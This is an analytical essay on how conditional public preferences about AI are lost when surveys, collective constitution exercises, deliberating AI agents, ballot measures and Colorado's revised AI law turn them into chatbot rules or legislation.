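Suppose ten people compare a warm, chatty reply with a plain one. Four always prefer the warm reply, three always prefer the plain one, and three prefer the warm one only if the user knows she is talking to a machine. The raters know they are looking at a chatbot's replies, so they will probably imagine a user who knows it too. The warm reply then wins by seven votes to three, and its score is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the plain reply's. If the raters had seen that the user took the chatbot for a person, the warm reply would have lost by four votes to six and scored about 0.41 below the plain one. Because no rater saw such a user, the training data don't record the condition, and adding more raters to the same comparison wouldn't change that.

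Votes on short statements lose conditions more visibly. Someone who sees "The AI should be warm and friendly" can agree, disagree or pass, but can't answer "yes, if the user knows it is an AI". She may be able to add her own statement with that condition, but it will count only if enough other people see it and agree.

### Writing one condition out as a rule

In the 2023 Meta forum, 51.7% of American participants ended up in favour of chatbots being as humanlike as possible if users knew, and 18.7% were in favour without that condition. Suppose a developer wants to turn "chatbots may be humanlike if the user is informed" into a rule that a model could follow. A first draft might be:

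> You may chat in a warm, personal way once the user knows you are an AI. If nothing in the conversation shows that they know, tell them first. Never claim to be human unless the user has asked for fiction. If the user later seems confused about what you are, tell them again.

The survey left nearly all of these details undecided.

| Undecided in the survey | Choice made in the draft |
|---|---|
| Does "humanlike" cover jokes, a name, a voice, or claims to have feelings? | A warm style is fine, a claim to be human is not |
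| Does a line in the terms of service count as informing the user? | No, the conversation itself has to show it |
| How long does the information last? | Until the user seems confused |
| What should the model do if it can't tell? | Inform the user first |
| Can the user waive the condition? | Only for fiction |
| Must other people who read the messages know too? | No |
| Are children or confused adults ever "informed"? | Not covered |
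| Is the humanlike style on by default, or must users ask for it? | Not covered |

Nearly half of the American participants did not favour humanlike chatbots even when users knew they were talking to an AI, so a developer could respect the survey equally well by making every chatbot plain until the user asks for something warmer. The model may also lack the information to determine whether its condition holds. If an app displays "You are chatting with an AI" above the conversation, the text that reaches the model might not include the label, so the developer would have to change the software as well as the training.

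A test of the rule would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user knows. Let h₁ be the share of humanlike replies when she knows and h₀ the share when she doesn't. The rule requires h₀ to be close to zero but sets no target for h₁, because "may" permits humanlike replies without requiring them. For the warm chatbot trained on the seven-to-three vote, both shares would probably be high. A test that measured only how much people liked its replies would not detect the high h₀.

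### Three attempts at the whole route

Three exercises have covered most or all of these steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes how Konya, Schirch and colleagues developed guidelines on three subjects with money from a programme run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used public input to revise its rules.

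| Exercise | Participants | What they contributed | How organisers combined it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults from a survey company | Votes on short statements | Multiplied the agreement rates of two opinion groups | An experimental model |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,500 Americans per subject, from Prolific | Written answers, and votes on other people's | Took the lowest agreement in any demographic group | Guidelines, but no model |
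| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of four replies, with reasons | Looked for patterns of disagreement with its existing rules | Changes to those rules |

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model uses a principle to choose between two possible replies, and its choices replace those of a human rater. Anthropic had written the constitution for its Claude models itself, but for the experiment it asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

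Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, and the organisers excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. Participants wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

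To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. If p₁ is the share of the first group that would agree with a statement and p₂ the share of the second, then

group-aware consensus = p₁ × p₂.

Huang and colleagues took the top statements until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement therefore needed about 85% agreement in each group, and it could not qualify if either group fell below 72%. "Pass" votes counted against it just as "disagree" votes did.

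Such a high bar probably favours safeguards over conditional permissions. If both groups had the same opinions as the American participants in Meta's forum, "chatbots may be humanlike if users know" would score 0.517 × 0.517, or about 0.27, and fail. "Chatbots should tell people that they are AI" might easily pass, and the constitution would then require disclosure without saying that chatbots may be humanlike.

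Conditions were also hard to preserve after the vote, because the organisers rewrote each successful statement to begin "Choose the response that...". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A principle in this form favours as much of a quality as possible, without specifying when that quality is wanted. The original version of Constitutional AI, which Huang and colleagues followed, uses one randomly drawn principle for each comparison. Principles about friendliness and honesty would therefore apply in different comparisons, and nothing would teach the model that one depends on the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

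A conditional rule could read, "If the user doesn't know that you are an AI, choose the response that tells them". Rules like this need fine control over a model's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles made models fairly harmless, but specific principles gave finer control.

### Did the model follow the public?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and age. It did about as well as the other model in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%).

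However, the public's model resembled every political group less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 points, on a test that compares a model's answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer polls the way people do. People can want a model to act differently from how they would act themselves, so a developer can't find the public's rules just by making a model imitate the public.

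None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed its principles. *SpecEval* (2025) later tested 16 commercial models against their developers' published rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average adherence, at 84%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Newer models have replaced both, but the audit shows that a developer can publish a rule and still sell a model that often breaks it. A conditional rule needs to be tested both when its condition is met and when it isn't, because a model that always acts as if the condition is met will pass every test where it is met.

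In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3.

### An "if" that disappeared

Participants in Konya and colleagues' study could state conditions in their own words. They learned about a subject, wrote what they thought AI assistants should do, and voted on what others had written. The subjects were medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

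For each answer, Konya and colleagues estimated the share of every demographic group that agreed, then ranked answers by the lowest of these shares. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with an answer, it scores 0.6 and ranks below an answer that 70% of each group agree with, which scores 0.7. Each written answer received only about 20 votes, so a statistical model had to predict most people's agreement with most answers.

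GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then turned the top answers into policy clauses. In one published example, a participant had written that if a user clearly intends to make a health decision with vaccine information, the AI should prioritise reputable medical sources and recommend talking to a professional. The resulting clause required the AI to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies, but left out the condition about health decisions. GPT-4 scored how well the answer justified the clause at 0.8 out of 1, even though "if A, do B" does not justify "always do B". Dropping the condition did little harm here because reputable sources are harmless enough in any conversation, but dropping the "if" from "be humanlike if the user knows" would reverse some people's answer.

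The process could catch such mistakes, because the organisers chose 7 to 15 of the 30 or 40 clauses by hand, experts revised them, and about 1,000 new participants voted on the result. Some final clauses did contain conditions. One forbade the AI to suggest that a user might be dying, unless it was urging them to call for help in an emergency. Overall support for the three sets of guidelines was 75% to 81%, and support did not fall below 70% in any demographic group. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Those votes show that people found the guidelines acceptable, but someone whose condition had been dropped could still have voted yes.

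### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 exercise, participants ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious matters without reading the Spec, and an AI model ranked the same replies according to it. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of replies, guessing would have produced 50%. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

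OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Nobody had to state this as a condition, because the researcher found it by asking why people had ranked the replies as they did.

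OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that limit and makes clear that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the politician, party or topic. Many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to narrower audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, although a large share of participants supported it.

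The erotica proposal was conditional on the user's age, which a chatbot usually can't determine, so OpenAI wanted more research and product work first. Participants had also judged the replies without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots. It would therefore be unfair to say that OpenAI simply overruled the public here. The political decision is harder to judge from outside, because participants had ranked single replies, while OpenAI was worried about millions of them.

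OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant, whereas Konya and colleagues at least partly did so in their final vote. With an hour of the participants' time, OpenAI might have learned which of their conditions were missing from the proposals.

### Criteria instead of rankings

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a successor, uses the reasons the same participants gave. It provides about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own. The full dataset keeps all usable criteria, while a "core" version keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility.

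Conditions appear in the full version but tend to be missing from the core version. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one participant wanted the reply to "stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence". The core version omits that condition and calls for thorough pros and cons so users can form their own conclusion. On the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, a participant wanted no moral or religious commentary "unless asked". The core version requires the model to mention effects on gender equality whether or not anyone asks.

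Hitzig and colleagues' scoring system also gives less weight to criteria that participants wrote in themselves. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Each written-in criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore gets twice the weight of a written-in one with the same average rating, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

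In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, the versions with and without conditions both matched the crowd's ordering of two replies about three-quarters of the time. Dropping the conditions made little difference. They may rarely matter, but the follow-up couldn't have shown much of their value because it compared replies to the same prompt and did not vary whether a condition held.

### AI agents that speak for people

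Someone who could answer questions about every new case would not need to put all her conditions into one rule. Few people have the time, so researchers have begun to test AI agents that interview a person and then deliberate for her. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans from Prolific try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget without discussion.

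Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows how far each process exceeded the single AI, in standard deviations. The percentages in the second and third rows are calculated from the published differences.

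| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction when comparing all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

So the 68% is the most favourable of three results on satisfaction. "Direct discussion" also didn't involve other people. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among people.

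Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but the task gave the agents few conditions to represent. A budget can show that someone wants 40% for privacy, but not that she wants it only if an independent body spends the money. Anthis and colleagues had first let agents write policies in ordinary language, in 1,000 deliberations on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. Using a budget instead forced them to disagree, but left them no way to express such conditions.

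### Which agents get their way?

In another 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how similar the group's budget was to the one each simulated person had wanted. The similarity score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 80.

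Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers and speaking later also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the four other models. These advantages have nothing to do with how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. If such a process decided anything important, people who knew these tactics or could afford a better agent would have an unfair advantage over everyone else.

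Conditional accepters might do especially badly, because someone who tells her agent "I could live with this if..." gives it something to concede, while a firm opponent does not. This would be easy to test by giving some simulated people conditional instructions, but Anthis and colleagues didn't do so.

### Can an agent carry a person's conditions?

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where agents deliberate while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and uses them to write opinions on whatever subjects come up. Users can also ask to be interviewed on a particular subject first.

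If agents relied on their users' views, agents with different users should write different opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the subject averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions followed an interview and the people who wanted one may have had more unusual views. Still, agents seem to have filled gaps in their notes with what the underlying model would have written anyway.

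A person's notes may show that she accepts AI in hospitals if a doctor checks the results. When the deliberation turns to AI in courts, the agent has to guess both her view and her conditions, and its guess will be worded as confidently as something she said.

Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked what their agents submitted. Correcting an agent's notes does not change opinions it has already submitted.

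The site combines opinions by letting agents propose statements and rank them. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare the winning statements with those from nine other methods. The site's statements were the most representative of the agents' views, but the judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single AI told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the agents less well. More people can find something to reject in a statement that names who must do what, and by when. Conditions consist mostly of such details, so searching for a statement everyone can accept tends to remove them.

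### Does public input make the rules legitimate?

Without public input, a few employees would still have to decide how a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should behave. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, reached by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than for the one true morality. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a written constitution is easier for outsiders to understand and debate than the choices of anonymous raters. This is a benefit even when the process behind the constitution is flawed, because a user whose condition is missing can point to where it should be.

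The public is still far from controlling these processes. OpenAI picked the prompts, generated the replies and decided which proposals to accept, and it warned that it was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. Anthropic's moderators decided which statements were relevant. A company has to make some of these decisions, since it knows what its models can do and will be liable if they cause harm. But it also makes money from its models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it declined a proposal for safety or for profit. OpenAI did publish its data and some of the proposals it declined, so others can check how it interpreted the answers.

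It is also unclear whose opinions should set the rules for a product used worldwide. The Anthropic experiment asked only Americans. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and all of them had to read English. The Collective Intelligence Project has since started Global Dialogues, which repeatedly asks people in many countries about AI. The project says this is not a representative poll, so its percentages can't establish what the world wants, but it can reveal conditions that an American sample would miss. Even with perfect samples, someone would have to decide what to do when countries disagree. After Meta's 2023 forum, a narrow majority of Americans but a minority of Germans were willing to let chatbots give potentially offensive answers if users knew, so a majority rule would allow these answers in the United States but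 not in Germany.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the Anthropic process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects a large minority that votes together, but not a small one spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and 95% of everyone else agrees, agreement is 85.5% in each group and the product is 0.731. The statement passes although the whole minority opposed it. If the minority all want a certain safeguard, 80% of everyone else agree and the rest choose "pass", the product is 0.67 and the safeguard fails although nobody voted against it. The disability principle passed because most people without disabilities supported it too.

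AI models have an advantage over laws because they can treat each user differently. A person who wants a plain chatbot can turn off its warmth, and one who wants frequent reminders that it is a machine can ask for them, so a majority doesn't have to decide for either of them. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults. But settings protect only the person who controls them. Someone who receives a message written by a chatbot, or walks past a stranger wearing AI glasses, has no settings to change, so her conditions for accepting AI have to be in the rules that apply to everyone.

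## Can conditional answers guide laws and regulators?

Rules that apply to everyone, including a stranger who walks past somebody's AI glasses, usually have to be laws. Lawmakers can use opinion data to choose which problems to address, set limits, design safeguards, or claim that the public has consented.

### What each use requires

Setting an agenda requires the least evidence. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little". A committee chair deciding whether to hold hearings needs little more than these figures and some idea of how much people care.

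To set a limit, lawmakers need to know how acceptance changes with the amount of whatever they are limiting. Four Ohio communities voted in November 2026 to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. To choose such a figure from public opinion, a pollster would have to describe data centers of different sizes to random groups and find the size at which support falls below half. Politico used part of this method when it asked about data centers that add $5 or $50 to a monthly energy bill.

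A survey meant to help design a safeguard should compare acceptance of the same use of AI with and without it. The survey should also tell respondents what the safeguard would cost and describe it concretely enough for an inspector to check.

Consent has the strictest requirements, because the people affected have to know the terms, be able to refuse them, and then get what they agreed to. A survey of 1,000 people can show roughly how many would agree, but the respondents can't agree on behalf of everyone else. Polls are therefore better at refuting a claim of consent than at establishing one. If a poll shows that most people in a town oppose a data center, its developer can't honestly say that the town has accepted it.

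### How 80% support can leave no majority

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about an AI system that decides on loans. Twenty accept it whatever the conditions and 20 never accept it. Another 30 accept it only if a human approves each decision, and the last 30 only if the company that made it is liable for its mistakes.

| What the law requires | Support |
|---|---|
| Neither condition | 20% |
| Human approval | 50% |
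| Company liability | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

A pollster who asks whether the system is "acceptable under the right conditions" will also find 80% support. A law with both conditions would get the same support, so the figure is a fair guide if the legislature can pass both. But the conditions may be incompatible. If a bank employee approves every loan decision, for example, the company may refuse liability, arguing that the employee made the final choice. If no law can contain both conditions, no available policy gets more than 50% support, although 80% still say they would accept the system under the right conditions.

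The gap grows as people's conditions become more varied. If the 60 conditional accepters split evenly among k different conditions, a law with one of those conditions gets 20 + 60/k percent support. When k is 6, the law gets 30% support, while the general question still gets 80%.

Even when the conditions are compatible, voting on them separately can defeat them. Suppose the legislature takes up one condition at a time, and people vote only for the condition they need because any other would make loans slower or more expensive. Human approval and liability each get 30 votes and fail. The resulting law has no conditions and only 20 supporters, although 80 people would have supported a law with both.

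Someone who claims a mandate is saying that voters have authorised a particular policy. If the claim rests on conditional answers, they therefore have to show that a single policy meets enough people's conditions. Counting everyone who would accept some version of the policy doesn't show this.

### What the data center ballots asked

On November 3, 2026, American voters decided an unusually large number of local questions connected with AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which CNBC described as all restricting construction in some way. That description is wrong for 13 of the measures, which would have permitted or endorsed data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by what they proposed.

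| Proposal | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or nearly all | 12 | Approved |
| Stop development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for big projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
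| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone or open a site for data centers | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require extra review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only the last result, from Harwood, North Dakota, favored the industry. Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, includes a passage from Mother Jones saying that voters everywhere else banned data centers or halted all the planned ones. This overstates the results, because nine of the measures were not legally binding and several others only added a step.

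A few measures came close to offering a regulated option. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that exceed 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and it set enforceable standards for their effect on the community. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on one site if the project costs more than $450 million. Perry, Ohio, requires the guarantees. These three measures and Harwood's review mainly set terms, and voters approved three of the four. Bans on large data centers are also partly conditional, because they don't apply to small ones.

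However, each measure was a yes-or-no question, and rejecting a ban would usually have kept the existing rules. Voters couldn't choose among a ban, a data center with strict conditions and one without them. In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, support for a local ban depended heavily on which of those alternatives people were offered. The votes therefore can't show how many people would have accepted a data center with strict conditions.

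People can also oppose a regulation because they want a stricter one. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) reports that residents of Mason, Michigan, collected 700 signatures against an ordinance regulating data centers because they thought it inadequate. The city council then repealed the ordinance. Without knowing the residents' reason, someone could mistake their petition for support for unrestricted building. Harwood's voters may likewise have disliked the review for being too strict or too weak.

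Such distinctions disappear when analysts total the results. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an online results tracker, labeled each side of every question "Restrict" or "Allow". This makes differently worded measures comparable, but it groups people who want a say on big projects with people who want no data centers at all.

### Did the polls predict the votes?

In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, which used a probability-based panel, 49% of respondents opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Ballots have no neutral answer, and among respondents who took a side, 70% were opposed. By the summer wave, the neutral share had shrunk to a quarter and opposition among those who took a side had risen to 81%.

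The published local results are close to the later figure. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said no to an advisory question on whether the council should approve AI data centers. In four Illinois townships, at least 74% voted against them, with a high of 83% in Chouteau. Neutral people could still have decided such a vote in early 2026, when data centers would have won by 51% to 49% if every neutral person had voted in favour. By summer, data centers would have lost by 61% to 39% even with all the neutral votes.

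Forty results out of 41 look far more lopsided than the survey, but counting places exaggerates a lead. If opposition among voters averaged 70% across towns and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 98% of towns, or 40 out of 41, would have a majority against data centers.

The agreement is encouraging, but the votes are an imperfect test of the polls. The towns were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project or a campaign has already caused a dispute. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Annenberg surveyed adult citizens across the country, many of whom don't vote in midterms. It asked them about data centers in general, while a voter in Wilmington, Ohio, was deciding on particular pieces of land. There were also months of campaigning between the survey and the vote. Any of these differences could have made the results diverge, so part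 of the close match may be luck.

The votes are even weaker evidence of whether people accept AI. Annenberg's topline report compares both survey waves, which included 1,241 of the same people. Opposition to data centers rose by about 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, which a safety rule for AI models would not address.

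### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement makes public acceptance a condition of policy. It proposes a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only with scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described it in its newsletter.

Dean Ball, the policy researcher who had helped write the joint poll on SB 1047, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Ball objects that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A real prohibition would have to define the forbidden research, name an enforcer and deal with countries that refused to join. People who agree on one sentence may disagree on all of these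 points, just as the 80 people who accept the loan system "under the right conditions" may not agree on a law.

The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. A prohibition can also begin without a treaty. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA experiments while they worked out safety guidelines. Mowshowitz reads the statement as the modest claim that nobody should, under anything like present conditions, take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecast a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time.

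Ball judged the statement as a draft policy, while Alexander defended it as a way to set an agenda, which it does well. But "strong public buy-in" would eventually have to become a pass-or-fail test, and the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, to what, or by how much.

The institute's own 2025 poll of Americans illustrates the difficulty. In it, 16% already accepted development and 34% wanted proof first. If scientists reached consensus and everyone kept to their answer, acceptance would rise to 50%, or to 70% if everyone whose answer was ambiguous or missing also accepted. If a fifth of the 34% didn't believe the scientists, the 50% would fall to 43%. Nobody has set a threshold for deciding whether any of these figures counts as "strong".

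To measure acceptance credibly, researchers would need to fix the threshold, the countries and the wording in advance, so that neither side could choose them after seeing the results. They would run the survey only after scientists had reached their consensus, and would describe a particular plan, including who would control the system, who would share the gains and who could shut it down. The possible answers would need to include "never", "not yet" and "yes, on these terms". A deliberating sample could show whether people still supported the plan after discussing the arguments against it.

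Sample size would be a smaller problem than timing. If the threshold were two thirds and true support were 70%, a simple random sample of about 730 people would usually be enough to tell them apart. Unequal weights would raise that number to about 1,200 per country if the loss of precision were the same as Annenberg's. But a single favorable result could soon be out of date. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between two surveys four months apart, so support for something as consequential as superintelligence should hold up over several surveys before anyone relies on it.

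Even then, the surveys would estimate willingness, not record a decision. The institute objects that companies are pursuing the technology without what Hardin calls "broad public consent". By that standard, lifting the prohibition would also require a vote by the public or by elected legislators, who could use the surveys as evidence. Imposing the prohibition would have to meet the same standard, and its supporters can't assume they have consent either. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 21% chose a conditional ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was guardrails.

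### How Colorado rewrote its AI law

In Colorado, we can trace how opinion data affected a law. In 2024 the state passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

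In October 2025 Polis appointed an 18-member task force to revise Colorado's 2024 AI law. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the task force's meetings were not fully open to the public. *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* (Government Technology) reports that its members came from organisations representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, and companies that make or use AI.

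In March 2026 the group announced unanimous agreement. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) quotes Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, as saying that "there were many caveats to their 'yes' votes". The unanimous vote was therefore partly a set of conditional answers. Unlike poll respondents, the members could insist on their conditions, because any large group could block the deal. A tentative agreement in August 2025 had collapsed within half a day under pressure from lobbyists, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

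The legislature received the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1 and passed it by May 9 with only eight votes against. Polis signed it on May 14. The act drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and replaces a law that never came into force (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

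Public opinion helped put the subject on the agenda. Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of both laws, said that polling "on data centers and all the other stuff" was going badly and that "people want us to do something". But a poll on data centers is weak evidence of what people think about automated loan decisions, and a wish for "something" doesn't determine what the law should contain.

There is little sign that conditional or deliberated opinion shaped the safeguards. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at a Senate committee hearing, 21 of whom spoke for organisations. It mentions no polls, including Stanford's deliberative poll on the proposals in the 2024 law, which was held in the month Polis appointed the task force. Some members may have read the results, but the public accounts explain the bill's contents well enough without them.

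The hearing allowed conditional answers. Twelve witnesses supported the bill, one was neutral, and ten "testified to amend" it, which is the legislative equivalent of "only if". Each of those ten could name the clause that had to change, which few survey respondents could do. However, a hearing collects conditions only from people who have the time to attend or an organisation to send someone.

Survey evidence might have supported a different compromise. In the Program for Public Consultation's national survey, 79% favoured requiring AI to be tested before it is used for important decisions. The impact assessments were the part of the 2024 law closest to that requirement. According to the Miami Herald, Rodriguez wanted to keep them but gave them up because venture capitalists and startups objected. The survey had included arguments against testing, but its respondents wouldn't have to pay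 for it. There was also opposition from outside Colorado, which even a perfect poll of Coloradans wouldn't have removed. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a critical executive order in December 2025 and a federal lawsuit that led to a halt in enforcement.

### Why popular conditions can lose

A condition can have majority support and still lose if few people care about it enough to act. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business groups tend to win when an issue's salience, or importance to voters, is low, because politicians then depend on the groups' expertise and have little to fear from voters.

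Automated decisions seem to fit this description. In April 2026, the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) found that 78% of likely Colorado voters would ban companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages, while nearly three quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice. The group campaigns on the issue, and respondents who were new to it may have reacted mostly to the poll's description. With so few voters familiar with the practice, a legislator who ignored the result would have had little reason to expect to lose votes over it at the next election.

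Data centers had become a major public issue by then or soon after. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44% between Annenberg's two surveys. In August, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described spreading opposition that had changed the elections. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". In a national poll that Miller cites, more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. That figure probably exaggerates their importance, since people asked about each issue separately can call any number of them crucial.

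Strong public attention led to action, but not necessarily to well-designed conditions. Only four of the 41 ballot measures mainly set terms for building, while Colorado's negotiators wrote detailed safeguards largely in private. Pollsters could help legislators by asking people how much each condition matters to them, as well as whether they want it. For example, they could have respondents choose which condition to keep if a bill could contain only one.

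### Conditions on paper and in practice

A law satisfies conditional accepters only if their conditions hold in practice. In the loan example, the law with both conditions has 80% support. If companies meet each condition in a share q of cases, an average of 20 + 60q percent of people would accept what actually happens. Under the same law, that is 62% if q is 0.7, and there is no majority if q is 0.5 or less.

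Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines "meaningful human review" in detail but limits companies' duty to offer it. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. This definition is much closer to what people seem to want from oversight than the percentages in the British visa experiment. But companies have to offer such a review only after a bad outcome, when the person asks, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Someone who accepts AI in hiring only if a human can overrule it can't tell from the law whether that condition will be met.

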